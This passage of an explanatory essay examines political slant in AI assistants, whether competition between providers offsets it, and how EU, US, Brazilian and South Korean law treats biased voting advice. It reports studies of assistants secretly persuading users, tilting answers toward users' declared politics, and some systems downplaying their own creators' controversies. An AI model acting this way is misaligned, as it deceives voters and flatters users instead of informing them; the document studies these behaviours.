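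Users have even less reason to leave an assistant when its political slant is hidden. In the eight-week experiment, secret persuasion made users slightly less willing to stay but no less active. Voters may never find out that they got bad advice about a judge, and customers who rely on an assistant for good code are unlikely to leave over a few doubtful answers about the school board.

### Whether rival models make different mistakes

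Tests outside politics suggest that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

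Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. However, accurate models' mistakes were more alike than those of inaccurate models, even across companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Voters may therefore get less varied advice as models become more accurate.

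Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes among *k* models is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

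where *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors. Here it was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. However many similar models one added, the total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 votes for human annotators, whose errors also overlapped, but much less.

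If political slants were as correlated as these errors, nine equal providers would offset one another about as well as two independent ones. The average net shift in the earlier example would then be about 1 percent of votes instead of 0.55 percent.

It is less clear how similar models are when they write freely, as they do when comparing candidates. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the evidence. For the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", the original study described two clusters of answers, while the reanalysis found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. The reanalysis also found that 20 to 32 percent of answers with different ideas counted as similar under the original study's threshold. The original study's answers met that threshold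 two to three times as often, so the effect may be real but smaller than first reported.

In political tests, chatbots from competing providers show both shared slants and differences. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had fairly similar political profiles, although their developers are American, Chinese and French. GPT was more neutral, and Grok differed on several proposals about migration, crime and gender. The chatbots tended towards the positions of the largest party, the Social Democrats, but Grok was equally close to the centre-right Moderates.

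Companies also differ in how their assistants respond to users' politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Grok's answers moved toward the user's declared side more than twice as much as Claude's, not counting refusals. Every system except Claude and Grok accommodated liberal users more readily than conservative ones.

The direction of a slant can also depend on the issue. Stray and colleagues found that most models' default answers leaned liberal on average, but most leaned conservative on a few issues. These slants might partly offset one another for a voter who weighs many issues, but not in a referendum on one issue, where the assistants could all lean the same way.

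Several causes probably make assistants alike. Rival models share much of their training text and many of their sources, their developers compete on the same benchmarks, and newer models are trained partly on text that older models generated.

A small dissenting provider can't offset much of a slant that the others share. Based on American shares of web visits, if Grok leaned one way and every other assistant leaned the other, the net shift would be 1.9 percent of votes instead of 2.

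### What economists learned from newspapers

Economists have long studied whether competition makes newspapers more truthful. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that a newspaper can profit from slanting its reports even if every reader wants the truth. Readers can't observe a newspaper's quality directly, so they judge it partly by whether its reports seem plausible.

Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that a senator is honest. The reader also thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be one that is always right or one that is right half the time by luck. If the paper reports that the senator is honest, the reader's confidence that it is always right rises from 50 to 62 percent (0.8/1.3). If it reports that the senator is corrupt, that confidence falls to 29 percent (0.2/0.7), even if the report is true. A paper that cares about its reputation therefore has an incentive to report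 what readers already believe.

In this model, slant shrinks if readers later learn the truth, and competition helps because a rival may reveal it. Competition should therefore work well against factual errors by AI assistants, such as giving the wrong date for an election, but poorly against slant in recommendations, which voters can't check in the same way.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer reached a more pessimistic result in 2005 by assuming that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. If all readers hold similar beliefs, competing newspapers slant toward those beliefs, and competition mainly lowers the price. If readers disagree, the newspapers divide the market and their slants move further apart. Someone who reads both newspapers can still get an accurate picture, but most readers won't read both.

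People seem to want chatbots that share their political views. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, 89 percent of liberals and 75 percent of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But in the survey of perceived slant, people of all parties preferred answers they considered unslanted, so an assistant that seems neutral could still win many users.

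Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat studied media capture, in which a politician buys favourable coverage or silence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* sketches their model. Suppose a damaging story is worth 10 million dollars to a newspaper that publishes it alone. The politician has to pay 10 million to silence one newspaper but 50 million to silence five, because each of the five could earn the full 10 million by breaking the story while the others stay quiet. Capture therefore costs more when there are more independent owners.

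In the essay's comparison of countries, the top elected official stays in office for about five years on average where the five largest newspapers have less than 75 percent of the audience, and for over ten where they have more. This fits the model, although long-serving leaders may also have helped to concentrate the press.

AI assistants could be cheaper to capture than news outlets. Three companies account for 93 percent of the chatbot visits in Momentic's data, and their chatbots mostly repeat stories that journalists have already published. A provider that leaves out a story therefore gives up no scoop and may lose few customers. The remaining protection is that voters could still learn about the story from independent newspapers and broadcasters.

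### Competition when no provider is on the user's side

A more recent theory suggests that competition can protect users even if every provider has its own agenda. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, require only that some weighted mix of the providers' goals matches the user's goal:

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

Here *u* is the user's benefit from an action, *U*ᵢ is what provider *i* gains from it, the *w*ᵢ are weights of zero or more, *c* is a constant, and *ε* is the largest mismatch. The formula must hold for every action and every state of the world.

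Suppose two providers both want voters to choose well, scored from 0 to 1. One also gains 0.3 whenever a voter chooses the left, and the other gains 0.3 whenever a voter chooses the right. The average of the two goals is the voter's own goal plus 0.15, whichever side the voter chooses, so the providers' political preferences cancel out and *ε* is zero.

In one version of the theory, each voter tries all the assistants and picks the best. If the voter ended up worse off than with a perfectly aligned assistant, either provider could win the voter over by offering one. If neither does, both must like the current outcome at least as much as the one a perfectly aligned assistant would produce. But the voter's goal is an average of the providers' goals, so the voter must like it at least as much too, which contradicts the assumption that the voter is worse off. More generally, the voter does at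 most 2*ε* worse than with a perfectly aligned assistant.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if the providers share a slant. If both get a bonus of 0.3 from votes for the left, no mix of their goals removes it. The smallest possible *ε* is then 0.15, and the voter could end up 0.3 worse off.

Collina and colleagues also tested the condition on opinion surveys. A weighted combination of nine models' answers generally matched an individual's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match. In separate simulations, adding a second provider often brought a large improvement.

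The theory makes demanding assumptions, as Collina and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that users use each assistant optimally and draw the right conclusions from its answers. It also assumes that providers reach an equilibrium and stick to the assistants they released, whereas real developers can change a system prompt in minutes. The theory is an especially poor fit for voters who defer, because comparing several assistants' political advice takes the kind of judgment they are trying to avoid.

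The original theory also assumes that all users want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who disagree. If providers can tailor their assistants to each person, competition can still serve everyone under a similar condition. If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, it may withhold useful information from all users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. Personalisation makes competition work better in the theory, but it also makes a slant harder for outsiders to detect.

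### Partisan assistants

Competition could also replace one shared slant with several partisan ones. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine et al., 2026) describes how this might happen without any provider planning it. Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants, and each company trains its model on feedback from its own users. The models then drift apart, which encourages more users to choose an assistant along party lines.

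Some evidence supports the first step. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. In 71 percent of cases, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback from simulated users. In each pair, one model's audience was 90 percent Democratic and the other's was 90 percent Republican. They then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. The two models answered 12 to 41 percent of the questions differently, depending on the model family. In every run, the differences matched the audiences' politics on average.

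The experiment was designed as a stress test, with audiences much more divided than real ones. With gentler training, the models in two families differed on less than 4 percent of the questions. The researchers don't know how companies use feedback from their customers. In a simulation of 5,000 users and four assistants, small initial differences grew only if users cared enough about politics and the models responded strongly enough to feedback.

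Partisan assistants might have little effect on the result of a general election, because their slants would favour opposing parties and many of their users would have voted for the favoured party anyway. They could have more effect in a primary, where nearly all the voters come from one side. Suppose 15 percent of all voters use the same assistant, and all of them support a party with 40 percent of the electorate. The assistant would then advise 37.5 percent of that party's voters. Under the earlier assumptions, its slant could move 0.75 percent of the votes in the primary, compared with 0.3 percent in a general election, and assistants that serve the other party would not offset it.

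If voters used different partisan assistants, they would also find it harder to argue from the same facts. A slant shared across assistants moves the total vote further in one direction, but partisan assistants could leave each side more certain that the other is misinformed.

### What the providers want

Competition should work best against slants that serve only one company. *Corporate Loyalty* found that some AI systems downplay their own creators' controversies. A user can get around this by asking a competitor's assistant, since its developer has no similar reason to protect a rival.

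Competition offers less protection when the whole industry has the same interest. AI companies all need data centres, electricity and text to train on. If a state voted on a special tax on data centres, every large provider would have a reason to oppose it, and none would have an obvious reason to support it. Public assistants and news organisations would be better placed to do so.

People at AI companies openly try to influence elections, but on regulation, at least, the industry's political money doesn't all go to one side. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026) that it has not donated to candidates or to super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have supported the super PAC Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation of AI. OpenAI says they did so in a personal capacity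 and that it doesn't direct the group. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards.

This spending shows that some people with power over AI assistants care who wins elections, so they plausibly have a motive to slant the assistants' advice. It isn't evidence that anyone has done so. Donations may even reduce the temptation, because they are legal and far less risky than secretly slanting a product. OpenAI, for example, reports 1.2 billion weekly users and could lose many of them in a scandal. An owner with strong political aims and plenty of money might still accept that risk.

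### Remedies

The most obvious way to strengthen competition is to make switching easier, for example by letting users take their stored memories and past conversations to a rival provider. This would help only users who have noticed their assistant's slant and can switch to an assistant without it. The transferred memories would also give the new provider clues about a user's politics, which it could use to personalise its answers from the first day.

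Regulators could block mergers that give one company too much influence over the news. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains why ordinary competition law may not prevent these mergers. Competition law mainly protects consumers from high prices, while a variety of news sources benefits everyone who lives under the elected government. When 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky, British regulators saw no threat to customers but objected because of the deal's effect on the variety of news.

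Prat's index is based on attention shares, which the essay proposes using to review mergers. In a hypothetical country described in the essay, two television channels have equal audiences, but one channel's viewers get no other news, so that channel's owner has far more power to mislead them. Similarly, an AI assistant should worry regulators less if its users also read newspapers than if they rely on it alone.

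Providers could keep their models from diverging by training them on feedback from a mixed population. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with two copies of a small model. The copies disagreed on 32 percent of new questions when each learned only from its own partisan audience, but on only 4 percent when both learned from the general population. For this to work across the market, competitors would have to cooperate, and someone would have to decide whose opinions to include. Pooled feedback would also make models more alike, so it could replace partisan slants with a shared one.

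*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a single assistant show users several personas with different views side by side instead of one finished answer. This could make deference harder, because a voter who sees two conflicting recommendations has to choose between them. But the same model would typically write all the personas' answers, and the developer would choose which personas to include. If the model had no information about a minor candidate, all of its personas would lack that information too.

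Governments could also fund a public assistant, much as Germany funds the Wahl-O-Mat. It would have no shareholders, and it could publish its sources and its method for comparing candidates. It would need protection from the government of the day, which has a more direct interest in election results than any AI company. If its builders started from an existing model, it would inherit many of that model's mistakes. A public assistant with 3 percent of users could not offset a slant shared by the rest of the market, but journalists could compare its answers with those of commercial assistants and investigate large differences.

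## What does election law say about AI that influences how people vote?

Brazil bans AI assistants from recommending candidates, even to voters who ask. The European Union and the United States have no such ban, and most of their election law would not cover an assistant that gave biased advice if no one had paid for the bias.

Suppose a general-purpose AI assistant tells two million voters to choose Brandt over Alvarez. No campaign has paid for this, and the developer promises neutrality and hasn't disclosed the bias. In Europe and America, the legal position depends largely on whether the developer meant to help Brandt.

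| Legal system | Accidental tilt | Deliberate tilt |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A few very large services must assess and reduce risks to elections | The same duties, and perhaps the rules on high-risk AI, manipulation or political advertising |
| United States | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if the developer acts alone, but it might have to report the cost or face a claim that it deceived customers |
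| Brazil | Banned | Banned |
| South Korea | A ban on ranking candidates binds media and civic groups, but may not reach a developer | The same ban, with the same doubt |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk and requires their providers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Point 8(b) of Annex III includes in this category systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote. It excludes tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

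Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Developers sell general assistants for tasks such as homework and coding, and promise that the assistants don't take sides. On a literal reading, the assistant that favours Brandt therefore falls outside the category, however many votes it changes. A start-up that built and advertised a voting adviser based on the same model would find it much harder to avoid the category. The rule could therefore burden an openly advertised voting adviser more than a general assistant that is secretly biased.

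If the developer had secretly instructed the AI to favour Brandt, a regulator could call that instruction better evidence of the developer's purpose than any advertisement, but would first have to find it.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so France's presidential election in April 2027 will take place before they apply.

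Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An accidental tilt is not a purposeful technique. Deliberate, hidden persuasion is more likely to qualify, but a regulator would still have to show that voting for Brandt caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment on basic income hardly changed anyone's mind, so they would probably have been too weak to fall under the ban.

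The Act separately requires the developers of the most powerful general models to assess large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation among those risks, including persuasion or deception aimed at large populations. These rules apply regardless of a model's advertised purpose, but they focus on its capabilities and would be poorly suited to dealing with a modest bias in one race.

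The Digital Services Act (DSA) fits the case better because it addresses effects. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify and reduce the risks their design poses, including risks to elections. The European Commission has added ChatGPT to this group as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

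*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that follow: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and public reports. OpenAI would have to look for bias toward Brandt even if it was unintended. But the DSA doesn't require ChatGPT to be impartial, and OpenAI is the first to decide which remedy is proportionate.

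It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function. That function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, but not all ChatGPT users use it. If the duties apply only to search, they would cover a recommendation that ChatGPT wrote after searching the web but perhaps not the same recommendation written from its training alone, though few voters would notice the difference.

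Other assistants can come under the DSA as part of a larger product. Google Search has been designated since 2023, so the DSA covers the AI summaries above its results, and X's designation lets the Commission examine Grok's answers there. National regulators have mostly issued warnings, such as the Dutch data protection authority's 2025 report on chatbots' voting advice. Digital Policy Alert classifies that report under consumer protection in *Data Protection Authority issued a report examining risks of using AI chatbots*.

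The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires labels that name an advertisement's sponsor. It covers messages by or for political actors, and other messages that are both likely and designed to influence a vote. Both kinds normally involve payment, in-house activity or a wider campaign. An accidental tilt in an AI's advice would not fall into the second group, because nobody designed it. A deliberate tilt might count as in-house activity, in which case each recommendation of Brandt would need a label naming the developer as its sponsor.

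### The United States

American courts have not settled whether an AI assistant's answers are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. A majority treated a platform's selection of posts as expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles, and held that a state may not rebalance private speech to fit its own idea of fairness. But the majority did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a company that leaves such judgements to AI has the same protection.

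The question of whether a chatbot's output is speech came up more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

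If courts extend *Moody* to assistants, a deliberate tilt could get more protection than an accidental one. A developer that tells its assistant to back Brandt is expressing a political opinion, which American law protects more strongly than almost anything else. It is harder to say whose opinion an accidental tilt expresses, though a developer could still invoke its users' right to hear the answer, as the company in *Garcia* did. In the EU, by contrast, more rules apply to a deliberate tilt than to an accidental one.

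Federal campaign finance law bans corporate contributions to candidates, but since *Citizens United* (2010), corporations may spend as much as they like on independent messages supporting a candidate. If the developer had coordinated its recommendations with Brandt's campaign, those recommendations could count as an illegal contribution. If it acted alone but openly told people to vote for Brandt, it might only have to report what it spent.

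If each answer costs 0.2 cents to produce, the two million recommendations would cost 4,000 dollars, about as much as a modest leaflet drop. That is above the federal reporting threshold of 250 dollars, but reporting so small a sum would make the recommendations look trivial. Campaign finance law measures influence by the money spent, which works reasonably well for television advertising but badly for an assistant that people already consult for free.

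An accidental tilt in an AI's advice probably wouldn't count as spending, because the law covers spending meant to influence an election. Republicans complained that Gmail's spam filter amounted to an illegal contribution from Google because it caught more Republican fundraising emails than Democratic ones. The Federal Election Commission dismissed the complaint in 2023, accepting that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. A developer could make the same argument about post-training that happened to favour Brandt.

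Even a deliberate endorsement might be exempt. The law exempts news stories, commentary and editorials from broadcasters, newspapers and other periodicals, unless a party or candidate controls the outlet, and the commission has extended this press exemption to websites. A developer could argue that its assistant gives news and commentary to the public. But an assistant has no editor who approves each answer, and it writes privately to one person at a time. The commission would have to decide whether answering people this way is a normal press function.

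Consumer protection law may be the best fit for hidden, deliberate bias. Federal and state laws forbid companies from deceiving customers about their products, as a developer would if it advertised neutrality while secretly favouring Brandt. This approach raises fewer free speech problems because it punishes the false promise rather than the political opinion. However, a developer could avoid liability by making no such promise.

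Laws against political deepfakes don't cover AI advice on how to vote. More than half of the states have such laws, which deal with fake images, audio or video of candidates. A federal bill that OpenAI supports, S. 1213, would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. An AI's advice to "Vote for Brandt, who supported 8,000 new homes" imitates nobody and may be entirely true. Bernard adds that the federal bills OpenAI supports don't seem to place any burden on the AI companies whose models produce the deceptive media.

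Deepfake laws may not survive legal challenges. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content, one because it violated the First Amendment and the other because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. That protection probably wouldn't cover an AI assistant's developer, because the developer's own product writes the answers.

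State legislatures passed laws on chatbots in 2025 and 2026, mainly to protect children and people in distress. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to make clear that users are talking to AI and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. A second California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Texas bans building or deploying AI to manipulate people into self-harm, violence or crime. None of these laws would require an assistant to treat Brandt and Alvarez equally.

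### Brazil's ban

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes binding rules for elections as well as judging disputes about them. In March 2026, seven months before a presidential election, it changed its rules on campaigning. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids companies that offer AI systems to:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates, campaigns or parties
- give political opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly

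The ban applies even when the user asks for a recommendation. It doesn't depend on payment, intent or disclosure, so the assistant that backs Brandt would break it in every version of the case.

The wording is so broad that it may also cover useful answers. Any list of candidates puts somebody first, which could count as prioritizing. An AI tool that matched voters with parties would rank the parties, even if it published its method and worked perfectly. If a voter explained her views in detail and asked which candidate came closest, answering her would be illegal.

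The assistants did not change quickly. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) found in April that chatbots were still answering the question of who was the best candidate. A research institute in Rio de Janeiro, ITS Rio, had tested seven assistants in March, before the rules took effect, and repeated the test in May with new accounts. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked candidates:

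| Assistant | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase, and without it the average falls slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. Meta had replaced the assistant's underlying model in April, which probably explains the jump, so the increase doesn't show that the ban backfired. The samples were also small, since the May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per assistant, and at that size a single answer changes a score by nine points.

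Because courts had not yet settled what the rule meant, ITS Rio also used a strict definition that counted any ranking, even a list of candidates in order of their poll results. In one answer, Claude declined to say who was best and then described the main contenders' standing in the polls. Such an answer is very different from "vote for Lula", but it can still hurt minor candidates. Few of the assistants mentioned Samara Martins, Hertz Dias or Rui Costa Pimenta, who were low in the polls.

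The campaign group Eko found more direct recommendations when its researchers put 25 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI between 24 June and 1 July, posing as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, reports that chatbots recommended candidates in the tests and that some answers changed with the voter's politics. The share of answers that were partly or wholly wrong ranged from 8 percent for Gemini to 24 percent for Meta AI.

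On 27 July, the court ordered providers with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to file a compliance plan by 16 August, 49 days before the first round (TSE, 2026). For AI systems, the plan had to describe the technical safeguards against vote recommendations, the defences against users who try to get around them, and how often the company tests both. The court could order an independent audit to verify a company's claims.

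Several features of the order made it weaker than it sounds:

- Results of the companies' safeguard tests stay confidential, so voters and researchers can't see how often the safeguards fail.
- Companies had to report substantial changes within 48 hours but not routine adjustments. A one-line edit to a system prompt could be either.
- A company that filed no plan faced a public listing, closer supervision and exclusion from the registers for political advertising. Exclusion means little to a company that already refuses such advertising.

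*Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed plans. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) relies on general safeguards instead of an election-specific filter. These include training the model to be objective, rules against campaign use, automated monitoring and human review. In the plan's example of a request ChatGPT should refuse, someone wants messages urging a group of voters to back a candidate. This is misuse by a campaigner, but the court's ban also covers an undecided voter who wants advice.

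In the plan, OpenAI also accepts no responsibility for candidate rankings from outside apps connected to ChatGPT, and it treats products that other companies build on its models as outside the plan's main scope. This is reasonable where OpenAI can't control the content. But a small app that used OpenAI's model to recommend candidates might have too few users to have to submit its own plan to the court. The ban would still apply to the app, though the court might never learn about it.

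In early September, a month before the first round of voting, Brazil's electoral prosecutors opened a procedure to investigate whether AI companies were breaking the rules. Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* reports that the prosecutors asked the court to share what it had learned in its meetings with the companies.

Brazilian courts find it easier to act against a candidate's deepfake than against an AI assistant's private answers, which don't give a judge a single video and a single person who benefits from it. In one deepfake case, a candidate had used AI to make celebrities such as Taylor Swift and Cristiano Ronaldo appear to support him. TSE (2026) treated the falsification as enough to break the rules, without proof that it could mislead anyone. *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) describes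 difficulties and novel interpretations in how the electoral courts applied the AI rules.

Open recommendations had apparently become less common by the eve of the election. A survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, found that assistants avoided telling people how to vote (Caparroz, 2026, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*). The ban may have helped, though several developers discourage recommendations in other countries too.

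However, when an answer mentioned both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, it named Lula first 98.7 percent of the time. Caparroz cautions that this isn't a sign of political preference. Alphabetical order can't explain it, since "Flávio" and "Bolsonaro" both come before "Lula". The assistants may have started with the president, or with the candidate who led most polls. If the court read "prioritize" literally, nearly all of these answers would be illegal, and the companies would have to randomize the order of names. Randomizing would be a sensible precaution anyway, because it has no downside for voters.

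### South Korea's middle course

South Korea's election law has a more precise rule, which predates AI assistants. Media organizations and most civic groups may compare candidates' policies and publish the results, but they may not score, grade or rank the candidates. They must also publish who did the comparison and the criteria and methods used, and keep the records until six months after the election.

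An assistant could follow such a rule by comparing Alvarez's and Brandt's housing policies without saying whose is better. The voter would still get most of the useful information, and an auditor would have records to examine. The assistant could still slant the comparison without breaking the rule, for example by omitting Alvarez's rent cap, but a published method would make the omission easier to challenge.

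It is doubtful whether the rule binds AI developers, because a general assistant is neither a traditional news organization nor a civic group. South Korea's newer rule on AI in elections bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. It does not cover recommendations, for the same reason that American deepfake laws do not.

### Disclosure, impartiality, silence and audits

Disclosure rules restrict what an assistant may tell people less than other kinds of regulation do. The EU already requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, but users can't learn from this whether the assistant favors a candidate. A more useful law would make developers publish their system prompts, main sources and a dated log of changes.

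Developers can't disclose a political tilt they haven't noticed, and a law that forced them to label their assistants "left-leaning" would lead to disputes about what counts as neutral. It would also be vulnerable in American courts. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law that required developers to disclose only the dates of updates would be easier to defend, because those dates are plain facts.

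A duty of impartiality would directly address political bias in an AI's advice. British broadcasters already have such a duty, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted fairly strict limits on political broadcasting. In 2013, it narrowly upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio.

The United States is much less likely to accept such a duty. The Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Five years later, it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers, even though the law's defenders argued that a few owners had come to dominate the press. AI assistants don't need scarce frequencies, so courts would probably compare them to newspapers.

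The duty also gives developers a strong reason to refuse political questions, because they would face fines for biased answers but none for unhelpful ones. Those refusals would hurt uninformed voters most.

**Silence periods** suit advertising better than AI answers. Brazil bans publishing new AI-generated content that uses a candidate's image, voice or statements from 72 hours before the vote ends until 24 hours afterwards, even if it is labelled. This gives rivals some protection against a fake video that appears too late for them to rebut. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) see both important advances and problems in the resolution as a whole.

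If assistants had to stay silent about candidates for those three days, voters would lose their help when they most wanted it, as the Election Day surge in Claude's logs suggests. A narrower rule could forbid developers to change an assistant's political settings in the final days, except to correct errors. The advice would stay available, and researchers would have time to test it before the vote. A full silence period would also probably be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1966, the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law under which a newspaper editor had faced prosecution for an election-day editorial urging people to vote a certain way.

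Audits can reveal a tilt without dictating what the assistant writes. They suit accidental tilts especially well, because nobody has to prove what the developer intended. But they need to start early. Brazil's rules gave companies at least ten working days to answer each request from the court, and the first round of voting was only seven weeks after the plans were due. Two successive requests could have used up more than half of that time.

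An auditor that could impose fines would also need a legal definition of bias, and whoever wrote it could pressure developers to favour one side. An auditor that only published its measurements would be less dangerous, and could still be useful if it published them early enough for voters, journalists and Alvarez's campaign to respond before the election.

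## What happens when governments set rules for an assistant's political answers?

A government that bans political bias in AI assistants has to decide what counts as bias, and that decision can give officials some of the power they meant to take from developers. Suppose a candidate named Brandt is already mayor and controls the office that checks assistants for bias. An assistant tells voters that a rent cap proposed by Brandt's opponent, Alvarez, would save a typical tenant 900 dollars a year. If the office calls the answer ideological and the developer removes it, Brandt may gain votes without persuading anyone.

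Officials may not need to give an order, because a developer with large government contracts can guess which answers would annoy the people who renew them.

### The American order on "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only those large language models that follow two principles, set out in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
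- Ideological neutrality: models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order responded partly to real mistakes, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, but the only dogma it names is one the president opposes.

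The order covers what the government buys, not the assistants voters use at home. A developer could sell agencies a separate version, but training two models is expensive, so changes made for the government may reach voters too. Trump also encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

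In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, user guidance, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, content filters, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. That last item could expose Chinese censorship, but read literally, it also covers changes made for the European Union or an American state. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

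Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation weakens the checks, but it also limits political control, because an official who can't choose the test has less opportunity to demand a particular answer.

The order allows vendors to satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example in a system prompt. This avoids most arguments about what is neutral. But vendors disclose these judgements to the agency, so voters won't see them unless someone publishes them.

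The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal purchases, then spent much of 2026 rewriting the terms for its own contracts. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare the first two drafts, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final version:

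| Version | What the contractor must do | What the government may test |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI follows the two principles | Compliance, using its own benchmarks |
| June 2026 draft | Ensure that it does | The same, without disclosing the benchmarks in advance |
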